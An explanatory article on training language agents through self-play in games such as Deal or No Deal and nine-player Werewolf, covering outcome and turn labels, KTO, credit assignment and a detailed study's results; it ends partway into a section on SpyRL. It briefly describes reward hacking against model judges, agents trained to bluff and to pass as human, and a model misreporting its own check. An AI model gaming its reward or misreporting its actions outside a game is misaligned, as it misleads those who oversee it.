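# Training language agents on games they play: generating the data and labelling it by outcome

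## What it means to train a language agent on its own games

A language agent is a language model that acts over many turns, by speaking or choosing moves, to reach a goal. Examples include a model that haggles over a price and one that bluffs in a parlour game with eight other players. One way to improve such an agent is to let it play a game thousands of times, record who won, and use the results to sort what it said and did into examples to repeat and examples to avoid. In the pure form of the method, the model produces the examples by playing and the game's rules determine who won, so no human writes or grades the examples.

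Training an agent on its own games is an old idea in board games, where it has worked extremely well. With language, it runs into two difficulties. A win is only weak evidence that any one thing the winner said was good, because a player can make several bad moves and still win. The agent also learns only from the games it plays, so its current habits determine which examples exist.

### The loop

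Training of this kind repeats five steps.

1. **Play many games.** The trainer (the person or team running the process) starts with a model whose current weights fix its *policy*, meaning its rule for choosing what to say or do. In *self-play* the same model, or recent copies of it, fills every seat at the table. The alternative is an *opponent pool*, a set of different models from which the trainer draws the players of each game.
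2. **Record each player's trajectory.** A *trajectory* is everything one player saw, said and did in one game, in order. It is made up of *turns*. A turn is one utterance or action by one player, and it is the smallest unit that trainers label. A game with nine players yields nine trajectories, no two alike.
3. **Label the record.** An *outcome label* marks a whole trajectory according to whether its player won or what it scored. A *turn label* marks one turn on grounds of its own, whoever won. The mark itself is either *desirable* (make this more likely) or *unacceptable* (make this less likely).
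4. **Train on the labels.** An optimisation program adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities move in the directions the marks ask for.
5. **Play again with the new model.** The new policy reaches situations that the old one never reached, and the trainer needs fresh games to learn from them.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein ran the loop in about its plainest form in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players chat about how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both score zero if their final proposals do not fit together. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games per round, and every game gave two dialogues, one from each player's side. The researchers then used *filtered imitation*, which means keeping the better-scoring dialogues, in this case those above the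 average, and training the model to copy them. They ran this loop for up to ten rounds.

When each player scored only its own items, the average score rose from 0.4 points to 5.8, out of a maximum possible average of 7.5 for two copies of the model. The two copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games before training and 96.4% after ten rounds. That works out to roughly six points per agreement both before and after training, so nearly all of the improvement came from reaching agreements more often. Liao and colleagues likewise saw no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics.

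Filtered imitation discards the poorer games, but other methods learn from them too. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single examples marked good or bad. Rival methods need pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one ranked above the other. Games supply few such pairs because each player responds once and play moves on. KTO also penalises the model for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of itself. Without a penalty like this, a model can raise its score while its grammar decays, or drift over many rounds of self-play into a language that people cannot follow.

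Reinforcement learning replaces the two marks with a numerical score and adjusts the model in proportion to it. The trainer first estimates a *baseline* b, the expected result for a given game and seat, and subtracts it from the actual result R. The difference, A = R − b, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a turn or a game went than the baseline. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the player who moves first wins 70% of the time. The baseline for the first seat is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a win from that seat has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss has one of −1.4. The baseline for the second seat is −0.4, so a win from there has an advantage of 1.4. An unexpected result therefore changes the model's weights more than an expected one. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate running average for each game and seat as the baseline. Without it, the models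 stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

### Werewolf, and three turns from a dataset

Much of the research uses Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a nine-player version with the following rules.

Three players are werewolves and know each other. The other six are on the village side and know only their own roles. Three of the six have special powers (the Seer, the Witch and the Guard), and the other three are plain villagers.

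Each night the werewolves secretly choose a victim. The Seer picks one player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The Witch has one dose of healing potion, which saves the werewolves' victim, and one dose of poison, which kills a player of the Witch's choice, but may not use both on the same night. The Guard can protect one player, including himself, from the werewolves, but not the same player two nights in a row.

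By day the survivors speak in turn and then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Nights and days alternate until one side wins. The village wins when all three werewolves are gone. The werewolves win when they have removed either all three plain villagers or all three special roles. Other versions end differently. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-player game in which the werewolves win as soon as they equal or outnumber the other players.

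A training dataset stores each trajectory as a series of turns. Each turn has a prompt (what the player knew at that moment), a response (what the player said or did) and a mark. The three invented turns below come from one player, the Seer, in a game that the village won two days later.

| Prompt, shortened | Response | Turn label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1. You are Player 4, the Seer. All nine players are alive. Choose one player to check. | Check Player 7. | desirable | desirable |
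| Day 1. You are Player 4, the Seer. Your check: Player 7 is a werewolf. Player 2 died in the night. Players 1 and 3 have said that they are plain villagers. Give your speech. | I am the Seer. I checked Player 7 last night and found a werewolf. Vote with me today. | desirable | desirable |
| Day 1, vote. As above. Player 7 has since claimed to be the real Seer and called Player 4 a liar. Name one player, or abstain. | Abstain. | unacceptable | desirable |

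Real prompts are a page or longer. They contain every earlier speech and vote, and they separate the facts that the game program guarantees from the speeches, which may be lies.

The last two columns differ on the vote. The Seer knew for certain that Player 7 was a werewolf but wasted its vote by abstaining. The others voted Player 7 out and the village won, so the outcome label marks the abstention as desirable. A model trained on that column alone becomes slightly more likely to abstain the next time it has the winning information. Working out which turns caused the result is the problem of *credit assignment*, which long predates language models. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described it as apportioning credit and blame among all the steps that led to a final reward, and thought it was one of the main reasons why reinforcement learning had so few practical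 successes.

### Why trainers turn to games

Ordinary conversations don't come with a score, so someone who wants to train a model to persuade or cooperate needs a way to tell good conversations from bad ones, usually by having a second language model grade them. Such judges are expensive and noisy, as He and colleagues point out, and they are vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained raises its score in ways the designers did not want. For example, it might learn to write in whatever style the judge favours.

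In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word unawares, while the defender tries to guess it. The attacker wins if the word appears in the defender's ordinary speech, and the defender wins if it appears in a declared guess, so a program can find the winner by searching the text. This removes the need for a judge that the model could flatter, though the model may still find ways of winning that its trainers dislike.

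The other attraction is that new games take only computing time to produce, and training uses a great many. The main training run by He and colleagues played 288 games for each of its 240 updates to the weights, or about 69,000 in all. Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level automatically, because the model plays both sides and its opponent improves as it does. More games do not always bring further improvement, however. In the Deal or No Deal experiments, scores had levelled off or begun to fall by the tenth round.

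Training agents on their own games goes back to TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, which began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. By the mid-1990s it lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by only one point. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days and stored every position with the eventual winner, an early form of outcome label. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In 2024 researchers began training language models this way, on Adversarial Taboo and Deal or No Deal. In 2025 SPIRAL trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, and their scores on mathematics tests also rose. Work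 in 2026 has moved towards games with hidden teams, with mixed results. By rewarding wins and penalising losses, He and colleagues raised a small model's win rate against a stronger opponent from 57% to 81%. But Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that wins and losses alone did not reliably teach such games. Some researchers now want the model to supply the games as well. In *SPADE*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a single model writes new training environments as code and then learns to act in them.

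### What language adds

TD-Gammon scored every legal move before choosing one, which was feasible because a roll of the dice in backgammon leaves about 20 legal moves on average. In a language game, a move is any string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> strings of ten tokens, while Tesauro put the number of positions in backgammon at a little over 10<sup>20</sup>. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, and a trained model gives them almost no probability, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, so the trainer sees only the few utterances that the model happened to produce.

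Hidden roles make those few harder to judge. In Go, both players see the whole board, so the position contains everything needed to work out who is ahead. In Werewolf, a player who says "I am the Seer" may be telling the truth or lying, and either may be the right choice. The effect of the claim depends on what each listener privately knows and whether they believe it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the final result mixes the effects of how well a player read the others, how it spoke, how the votes fell and how everyone else responded.

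In Go, the same stones land on the same points in game after game, so Silver and colleagues could chart how often AlphaGo Zero played particular corner sequences at each stage of its training. A Werewolf speech runs to several sentences and refers to the players and events of one game, so it will almost never recur word for word. A trainer therefore cannot compare the win rate in games where a player gave that speech with the win rate in games where nobody did. Replaying the same deal helps a little. In experiments by He and colleagues, each starting deal was played eight times with the same roles and seating, so that a lucky deal would not be mistaken for good play. But the eight games diverge as soon as the players begin to say different things. From then on, each sentence is linked to only one result, which it shares with everything else said or done in that game.

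## A full example: training a model to play nine-player Werewolf

Ye and colleagues mostly ignored this shared result. In their Werewolf study, they labelled each turn by its direct consequences, such as whether the Witch's poison killed a werewolf or how many votes a speaker drew that day. The study covers the whole process from raw data to games against people, and its tables are detailed enough to show which of its claims have strong numerical support. The team, from Fudan University and ByteDance, released the study in January 2025, and it appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

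### Learning the game by imitation

Existing language models didn't talk or plan like Werewolf players, so the team started from human play. Seventeen experienced players, some of whom had played more than a thousand games, annotated 331 games and typed out the reasoning behind each decision. The team didn't rely on transcripts of online voice games, which are easier to collect, because they leave out why players voted as they did. The annotated games contain 3,759 speeches, 2,698 night actions and 3,875 votes. The special roles were the Seer, the Witch and the Guard in 144 of the games. Another 134 replaced the Guard with a Hunter, who may shoot another player on leaving the game, and the other 53 had only seven players. The team kept a further 51 games for testing.

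The researchers then put together 25,000 training samples. About 12,000 came from the expert games, and another 12,000 were general instruction data unrelated to Werewolf. A further 380 explained the game's jargon ("goldwater" is a player whom the Seer has checked and found innocent), and 372 were questions and answers about tactics. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, to copy these samples. All the play was in Chinese.

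The samples teach the model to plan privately before it acts in public. Before a speech, it writes down which role it wants to appear to hold, what it thinks each other player is, and whom it wants the others to vote for. Before a vote, it writes notes on the day and a reason for its choice. Ye and colleagues say the model also writes its reason first for night actions, but their printed example of a Seer's check puts the target before the reason, so the written reason can't have informed the choice.

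*One Model, All Roles* (2026), a later self-play project, also begins by training its model on the study's expert games.

Imitation is limited here because the experts include losers as well as winners, and both made mistakes. It also left the model with rigid habits. The model played well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or more than three did.

### Playing the games and training on them

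To go beyond imitation, the team had a pool of models play each other in randomly dealt roles. The training settings list five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the two imitation-trained Qwen models and an imitation-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The general description of the method names more, including Claude and a *two-stage agent*, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning makes the decisions and a language model puts them into words. This difference matters later because Claude and the two-stage agent were also test opponents.

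The researchers took 20,000 labelled turns from these games, 12,000 desirable and 8,000 unacceptable. That is a small dataset by the standards of reinforcement learning. The expert games with the same roles averaged about 35 turns, so about 570 games of that length would provide 20,000 labelled turns if every turn were labelled.

KTO training then ran for 20 passes over the data. Each desirable example had a weight of 0.7 and each unacceptable one a weight of 1.0, which brought the total weights of the two groups close to balance (8,400 against 8,000). Ye and colleagues preferred KTO to online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps playing as it trains, because they expected online training to converge slowly with so many players and so many possible things to say. As a result, the loop ran only once, and the researchers think online training might reach a higher level.

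### The labelling rules

The labels came from rules about actions and votes, from the votes a speaker received, and from a second language model that checked speeches against the facts.

| Kind of turn | Desirable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Night action | Werewolves attack a special role (from day 2); Seer finds a werewolf; Witch saves someone on night 1; Witch poisons a werewolf (from day 2); Guard protects a special role (from day 2); Hunter shoots a werewolf | Werewolves attack nobody; Witch saves nobody on night 1; Witch poisons a villager (from day 2); Guard protects a werewolf; Hunter shoots a special role |
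| Vote | Villagers vote for a werewolf and remove that player; a special role votes for a werewolf | Villagers vote for another villager and remove that player; abstaining; not voting with the true Seer; if there is no Seer, not voting with most of the villagers |
| Speech, judged by votes | Werewolf survives the vote; villager gets no votes; Seer gets no villager votes | Werewolf loses the vote, or gets more than half the villagers' votes; anyone on the village side loses the vote; Witch gets werewolf votes and more than two villager votes; Seer gets more than half the villagers' votes |
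| Speech, judged by a model | No conflict with the observable facts of the game | Conflict with the facts |

The rules for actions and votes need only the game log and the true roles, so they are easy to apply. But they rely on information the players did not have. If two players claim to be the Seer and a villager sides with the false one, the villager gets an unacceptable mark, however convincing the impostor was. Several of the rules apply only from day 2, presumably because nobody knows anything on the first night. The Seer's rule also applies on night 1, when the Seer picks blindly among eight players, three of them werewolves. Finding a werewolf by luck that night earns the same desirable mark as finding one by deduction on night 3.

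The voting rules can also leave a player with no acceptable vote. Suppose there is no Seer and most of the villagers are about to remove an innocent player. Another villager will get an unacceptable mark either for joining them and helping to remove a villager, or for refusing and splitting the vote.

Ye and colleagues call the listeners' votes an excellent reward signal for speeches. Their reasoning is that a werewolf who loses the vote probably gave something away, and a villager who loses it probably said something that clashed with what others had seen. The votes also arrive within minutes of the speech, rather than two days later with the final result. But they depend on the listeners as well as the speaker, and three of the Seer's listeners are werewolves who want the Seer gone whatever the Seer says.

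The imitation-trained model sometimes made things up, so for the fact check the team had a strong outside model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, look for speeches that contradicted known events or themselves. The criterion refers to observable facts, which should spare a werewolf who falsely claims to be the Seer, since the other players can't observe anyone's role. A truthful Seer who loses the vote fits both columns of the table, desirable for accuracy and unacceptable for the result, and the table gives no order of precedence. *One Model, All Roles* is more lenient with bad turns. It gives a turn that fails its quality filters a reward of zero, so the turn gets no credit for a won game, but the filters don't train the model to avoid it either.

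### Against other models

The main test was a tournament in which one model played all six members of the village and another played all three werewolves. Each pair of models played 100 games, with each model playing the werewolves in 50 of them. The table gives the win rates of the 72-billion-parameter model before and after KTO.

| Opponent | Imitation only | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 88% |
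| GPT-4o | 60% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 62% |
| Two-stage agent | 55% | 53% |
| Imitation-trained 14B | 43% | 51% |
| Imitation-trained 72B | 50% (itself) | 58% |

The study's main result is an average win rate of 61% for the trained model, which includes a 50% for the model against itself. The average is 63% over the six other opponents, and 58% if GPT-4o mini, which nearly every model beat easily, is also left out. The reported 23% improvement over GPT-4o is the relative difference between the two models' tournament averages, 0.610 and 0.496. When the two played each other directly, the trained model won 65 games in 100.

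The model had much of that strength before KTO. Over the first five opponents in the table, the imitation-trained model averaged a 58% win rate and the KTO model 64%, so training on the labelled games added about six points. The KTO model won 58 of 100 games against the model it started from, but only 51 of 100 against the much smaller imitation-trained model. Luck commonly moves a win rate by five points in either direction over 100 games, so neither result rules out that the two models are equally strong. Together with the six-point gain, these results make a modest real improvement likely.

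Most of the opponents had also played in the training games: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and both imitation-trained models. GPT-4o was also one of the models the researchers named for checking facts. If the list of five models is the right one, only Claude and the two-stage agent were new. KTO gained six points and lost two against them.

The commercial models in the tournament all date from 2024 (GPT-4o mini from July, GPT-4o from August and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October). They are now several generations old, so the win rates are very weak evidence of how a model trained this way would do against current ones.

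The team also ran a tournament with the Hunter in place of the Guard, to test whether the training carried over to a game with a different role. The 72B KTO model averaged 56.3%, up from 50.7% for the imitation-trained model it started from. GPT-4o averaged 56.0% and beat the KTO model 54 to 46 in their direct games. The Hunter was absent from KTO training, but 134 of the 331 expert games used for imitation training included one. The result is therefore evidence that KTO on one set of roles doesn't harm play with another, but it doesn't show that the model can learn an unfamiliar role.

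### Against people

Fourteen people who had each played more than a thousand games competed against the 72B model. In 20 games, the model filled every seat on one side and people filled the other. The model won five of ten games as the village and seven of ten as the werewolves.

The reported 60% win rate against experts is based on 12 wins in 20 games, which is weak evidence. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the player could be clearly weaker than the experts or dominant over them. A team as good as its opponents would win 12 or more games out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

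The people and several models also played 30 games at mixed tables, with seats assigned at random. The KTO model won 61.8% of its games (±8.3 points), which placed it fourth among all the players, while the human average was 54%. Its lead over that average is slightly smaller than the margin of error, and a player's win rate in a mixed team also depends on its teammates. Both tests are consistent with the model playing about as well as experienced people, but they are too small to establish it.

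The human players also had to judge whether each of the other players was a person or a machine. They were right about the KTO model 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were right much more often about GPT-4o (76.6%) and the two-stage agent (76.1%), whose way of speaking or voting revealed that they were machines. But they were right about the imitation-trained 72B model only 53.0% of the time. The model therefore seems to have learned to sound human mostly by copying 331 games by real players, and KTO at least didn't undo this.

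### Taking the method apart

Ye and colleagues changed parts of the method and ran new tournaments to find out which parts mattered. The figures below are average win rates, excluding each model's games against itself. The last column gives the imitation-trained model's average in the same tournament, as a rough guide to where each version started.

| Comparison | Full method | Changed version | Imitation only |
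|---|---|---|---|
| 14B: turn labels or outcome labels | 0.545 | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| 14B: opponent pool or self-play | 0.534 | 0.483 | 0.499 |
| 14B: new games or labelled expert turns only | 0.534 | 0.374 | 0.499 |
| 72B: KTO on new games or copying desirable expert turns | 0.593 | 0.483 | 0.500 |

The comparison between turn labels and outcome labels is the most convincing. The model trained on outcome labels did worse than the one trained on turn labels against all three shared opponents: GPT-4o (55% versus 63%), the two-stage agent (37% versus 45%) and the imitation-trained model (47% versus 52%). It also did worse than it had before this training. If each pairing had 100 games, the gap between the averages is about 2.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a difference produced by luck alone), and luck would rarely produce a gap that large.

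Later work by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they rewarded a single Werewolf player only when its side won, its average reward rose to about 0.88 during training, then fell to about 0.38. When they instead rewarded players for working out roles and influencing votes, the win rate in nine-player games rose from about 10% to about 95%. But the two experiments differed in more than the reward. The first trained one player among fixed models, while the second trained a whole side together, so teammates could learn to coordinate.

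The evidence for the opponent pool is weaker. Both versions trained on 20,000 examples, and the pool version's five-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors, again assuming 100 games per pairing. When the two models played each other, they tied 50 to 50.

In the individual pairings, the self-play and pool versions each did well against the kind of opponent they had trained with. The self-play version had collected its data in games between copies of the imitation-trained model, and it beat that model 62 to 38, while the pool version beat it 52 to 48. GPT-4o was in the pool, and the pool version won 63% against it, while the self-play version won 44%. The two-stage agent is the fairest test of whether a pool teaches more general play, if it really was absent from training. Against that agent, the pool version won 45% and the self-play version 29%, which favours the pool, but this is only one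 pairing.

The model did worst when the researchers dropped the new games altogether, applied their labels to the turns in the expert games, and ran KTO on those. Its average win rate was 0.374, well below the imitation-trained model's 0.499, so this training made the model worse. One of its results is doubtful, because the table lists its win rate against the two-stage agent as 31% and the agent's win rate against it as 48%, and those should add up to 100%. If the model's win rate was actually 52%, its average rises to about 0.42, which is still the lowest in the tournament.

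Ye and colleagues conclude that playing new games is important. That is probably right, but the amount of data may also have differed. The expert games contain about 10,300 speeches, actions and votes, so they provide at most about half as many turns to label as the other versions trained on.

To test whether the unacceptable examples are needed, the team trained a 72B model only to copy desirable turns. It averaged 0.483, against 0.593 for the full method, though the full method won by only 53 to 47 when the two played each other directly. But the desirable turns came from the expert games, not from the games among the pool. The copying model therefore lacked both the unacceptable examples and the new games, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A clean test would train a model to copy the 12,000 desirable turns from the pool's own games and leave out the 8,000 unacceptable ones.

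### What changed in the model's play

Win rates don't show how a model's play has changed, so the researchers also counted particular behaviours in 50 games against GPT-4o. The largest change was in the Witch, who saved the werewolves' victim on the first night in 58% of games before KTO and in 100% afterwards.

The rise to 100% shows that KTO taught the model to follow the labels. It isn't independent evidence of better play, because saving someone on night 1 was one of the labels, and the Witch can do that every time without understanding the game. The fall in abstentions, from 6.7% of votes to 3.2%, is the same kind of result.

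Some other labelled behaviours can't be learned by rote. To poison a werewolf, the Witch has to work out who the werewolves are. After KTO, she poisoned a werewolf in 72% of games, up from 48%, and a villager in 26%, down from 38%. If both figures are shares of all games, she also used the poison more often, and the proportion of poisonings that hit a werewolf rose from about 56% to 73%. The Seer's second-night check found a werewolf 75.7% of the time, up from 60%. Each figure comes from 50 games or fewer, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but they are better signs of skill than the first-night rescues.

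The model seemed to get harder to catch when it played the werewolves. Playing the Witch against it, GPT-4o poisoned someone on its own side in 48% of games, compared with 32% against the imitation-trained werewolves. The other signs of confusion barely changed. As the Seer, GPT-4o found a werewolf 57.4% of the time, down from 60.4%, and as the Guard it protected one 34.7% of the time, up from 33.6%.

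The team also tested the models on the 51 expert games it had held back, where the speeches came from humans and not from models in the pool. The models had to identify each player's role and choose whom to vote for. KTO did not improve the 72B model's reading of roles. It put players on the right side 78.4% of the time, against 79.3% before KTO and 76.1% for human annotators. It voted for a werewolf slightly more often (73.8%, up from 71.1%), but it also abstained less (1.5%, down from 5.8%). If the researchers counted an abstention as a miss, the drop in abstentions is enough to explain the whole gain. This suggests that the model learned to read human players from the expert games, and that KTO mainly changed how it acted on those readings.

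### One game in detail

Ye and colleagues published one of the human games in full. Copies of the 72B model played the six villagers, and three people played the werewolves.

On the first night the werewolves attacked Player 7, one of their own, and the Witch used her only healing potion to save Player 7. The next morning the real Seer, Player 4, made a very short speech. Player 7 then claimed to be the Seer and gave the Witch and the Guard sensible instructions. The Witch announced whom she had saved and said that Player 7 sounded more like a Seer. The Guard agreed, and the players voted out the real Seer by six votes to three.

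The village recovered. On the second night the Guard protected the Witch from an attack, and she concluded that Player 7 had tricked her. The villagers removed Player 7 the next day. The Witch poisoned another werewolf that night, and the villagers voted out the last one on day 3.

Ye and colleagues defend the first-night rescue as the safest choice, since the Witch can't tell a real attack from a staged one and the victim may be the Seer. It may well be the safest general habit, but if the Witch always rescues the first-night victim, werewolves who know this can attack one of their own at no risk. That uses up the potion and may lead other players to trust the rescued werewolf.

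According to the game log, the Seer checked Player 8 on the first night, but in the speech the Seer reported checking Player 9. Either the log contains an error or the model misreported its own check, which is the sort of mistake the fact-checking labels were meant to remove. The researchers list occasional false statements in long conversations among the model's remaining faults.

The first day of this game is a good test of the labelling rules. Because the village eventually won, outcome labels would mark everything its players did as desirable, including the three village votes that helped to remove their own Seer. The turn rules clearly improve on this by marking those three votes as unacceptable, but they handle other actions less well. The two plain villagers who correctly voted for Player 7 get no credit because the vote failed, and the wasted potion is marked as desirable. The voting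 rule marks the real Seer's speech as unacceptable because the Seer lost the vote, although three of the six votes came from werewolves, who had every reason to vote that way whatever the Seer said. Player 7's false claim is marked as desirable because Player 7 survived the day.

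## Choosing the game and the opponents

A trainer starting from scratch has to choose a game and the opponents before labelling any data. The game's scoring rules determine which results count as good. Which habits produce those results depends on the opponents, so a habit that works against a copy of the model can fail against everyone else.

### How the players' scores are related

In a *zero-sum* game, such as Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *shared-score* game, all the players receive the same score. Haggling over a price is a *mixed* game, because each side wants a better price but both lose out if there is no deal. Werewolf is zero-sum between its two teams, and the players on each team share the result.

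Liao and colleagues used Deal or No Deal to compare all three kinds of scoring, because a small change to the reward turns the game from one kind into another. Two players bargain over five to seven items. Each player values the items privately and can score at most 10 points, and at most one of the two can reach 10. The players exchange messages until one submits a private proposal listing the items that player will take. The other must then submit a proposal without further talk. The deal counts only if the two lists together match the items on the table exactly.

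Let X be the value of a player's own items and Y the value of the other player's items. The player's reward is

R = X + λY,

where λ is a number between −1 and 1 that the trainer chooses. Suppose a deal gives one player items worth 8 points and the other items worth 5. With λ = 0 (mixed scoring), the rewards are 8 and 5. With λ = 1 (shared scoring), both players receive 13. With λ = −1 (zero-sum scoring), they receive 3 and −3.

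The training loop was the filtered imitation described earlier, with two copies of GPT-3.5 playing 500 games a round. The table gives average scores for the mixed and shared versions.

| Scoring | Partner | Before training | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Copy of the model | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Shared | Copy of the model | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Shared | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

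The shared scores are larger partly because they count both players' points. The best average two copies can reach is 15 with shared scoring and 7.5 with mixed scoring.

The human partners were crowdworkers who earned most of their pay from the points they scored, so they had a reason to play well. The gains carried over to games with these partners, although there was little theoretical reason to expect this. In some two-player zero-sum games, self-play provably reaches the best possible play if the model and the computing budget are large enough. There is no such guarantee for games that require cooperation, and earlier agents trained with copies of themselves had often cooperated badly with unfamiliar partners.

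When the score was shared, people also helped the untrained model by suggesting what it should propose. It averaged 4.6 points with a person and 0.7 with a copy of itself. Under mixed scoring, people had less reason to help, and the untrained model averaged 0.8.

In the shared-score games with people, the average score peaked at 11.6 and began to fall towards the end of training, before the tenth round. By the tenth round, the model reached agreement in 91% of games with a copy of itself but only 64% of games with a person. Since the best possible average is about 15, a 64% agreement rate limits the average to at most about 9.6, well below the peak. Liao and colleagues attribute some of the failed deals to people not reading the model's long messages to the end.

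These experiments date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 was a weak player even then. GPT-4, with no training on the game, averaged 4.3 points under mixed scoring and 8.8 under shared scoring when playing with a copy of itself. Much of GPT-3.5's improvement therefore came from fixing faults that GPT-4 did not have, and a current model would have less to gain.

### A habit that only worked between copies

In the zero-sum version, two copies of a model always average a score of zero, however well or badly they play, so Liao and colleagues tested each round's model in 100 games against GPT-4 and found no improvement. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time, although agreements between copies had become more common.

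The cause was a misunderstanding that the copies shared. The rules tell each player to list the items that player will take, but the model had learned to list the items the *other* player should take. Suppose there are three books and two hats, and the players agree that Player A will take the books and Player B the hats. If both players are copies of the model, A lists two hats and B lists three books. The lists still add up to the items on the table, so the deal counts, though each player receives the other's share. If B is a person who follows the rules, both players list two hats, nobody claims the books, and both score zero.

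Liao and colleagues attribute the habit to a shortage of good examples. So few zero-sum games produced a positive score that they also kept games in which the players reached a deal worth zero. With so few examples, a few lucky deals based on a misreading of the rules could shape how the agent played in the next round.

The scoring probably made the shortage worse. A player who expects to lose can prevent a deal and score zero instead of a negative number, so two good players have little reason to agree. Go and poker don't offer this option, since play continues until somebody wins. The failure is therefore better evidence against zero-sum bargaining than against zero-sum games in general.

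The mixed version nearly had the same problem. Untrained GPT-3.5 reached a deal with itself in 6.8% of games, or about 34 of 500, so the first round had at most about 68 successful dialogues to copy, which was enough. But two open-weight models of the time, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, scored so rarely that they couldn't improve from the first round. A trainer can check for this problem by first running a few hundred games with the untrained model. If the model almost never succeeds, the trainer needs an easier game or, as in the nine-player Werewolf study, some human games to imitate first.

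### Having a model write the games

Training on several games tends to produce a better all-round player than training on one. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained separate models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple trading game, and another model on all three. Each model then played Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at those three games and three new ones. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% on average, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on a single game. But at the trading game, it won only 33.2%, while the model trained on that game alone won 39.1%.

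Good games take people time to write, so the next step is to have a language model write them. Most earlier attempts checked only that the program ran. But a program can run and still declare the wrong player the winner, and a model trained on those results would learn to make losing moves.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by letting the language model write only part of each program. A fixed framework deals the cards, shows each player what that player is allowed to see, and assigns the rewards. The language model fills in a few short functions that determine, for example, which moves are legal, what a move does to the board, and who has won. There are three frameworks: one for placing pieces on a grid, one for betting on hidden cards, and one for trading resources. Each is based on one of the three SPIRAL games.

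The language model acts first as a designer, writing the rules in ordinary language, and then as an engineer, turning those rules into code. It gets a limited number of attempts to repair code that fails a test. Its games include Clampdown, in which a player captures a stone by trapping it between two others, and Target Sum, in which the winning hand is the one closest to a target without going over.

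Most of the tests use replay. The testing program runs two versions of a game from the same *seed*, a number that fixes every chance event, such as the order of the cards. It feeds both versions the same moves and compares the results. To check for leaks, for example, it changes the opponent's hidden cards and confirms that the player's view stays the same until the cards are revealed. To check that the symbols on the board don't affect the rules, it replays a game with new symbols and confirms that the same player wins.

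In another test, a simple bot plays each game to maximise its own score. Li and colleagues added this test after a trading game passed the others even though no swap benefited both players. Random players traded anyway, so the game looked normal. But players trying to win would never trade, so every game would end in a draw.

None of these tests can show whether the program matches the written rules. To check this, a model from a different family, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the rules without seeing the original code. The testing program plays both versions from the same 60 seeds and rejects the game if their results ever differ.

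To find out what each test could catch, Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in the three original games. The tests caught all 30. Three of the faults swapped the winner and the loser, and only the comparison with the second version caught those. The other tests passed because the games still ended properly, the rewards still added up to zero, and no hidden cards leaked. A swapped winner is about the worst fault a training game can have, because a model that is told three in a row wins is then penalized for making three in a row.

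The comparison can still miss a mistake that both models make. Li and colleagues therefore read the rules and code of ten accepted games side by side. Eight matched exactly. One had an extra rule for ending the game when a player couldn't move, and one rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. Both faults are minor, but ten games are a small sample.

Of 80 proposed games, 26 made it into the final collection. The published table of rejections covers only about ten of the other 54, so it's hard to judge how often the language model writes a usable game. With the three originals, the collection has 29 basic games, which come in 336 variants. Of these variants, 173 differ only in presentation, such as the symbols or the way the board is written out, and the other 163 change a rule or the size of the game.

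The variety of games seems to matter more than the number of trajectories. When Li and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger model's play, the small model's scores on reasoning tests rose as they added more kinds of game, but adding trajectories stopped helping after about 1,000.

These games involve very little conversation. Even in the trading games, players choose their offers from a menu of possible swaps. The games are good practice in planning and calculation, but an agent can't learn from them how to persuade someone or recognise a lie.

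### Turning a task into a game

Many tasks that people want language models to do better, such as summarizing or writing a story, have no winner. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a game around such tasks. Their method, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?, in which one player secretly has different information from the others.

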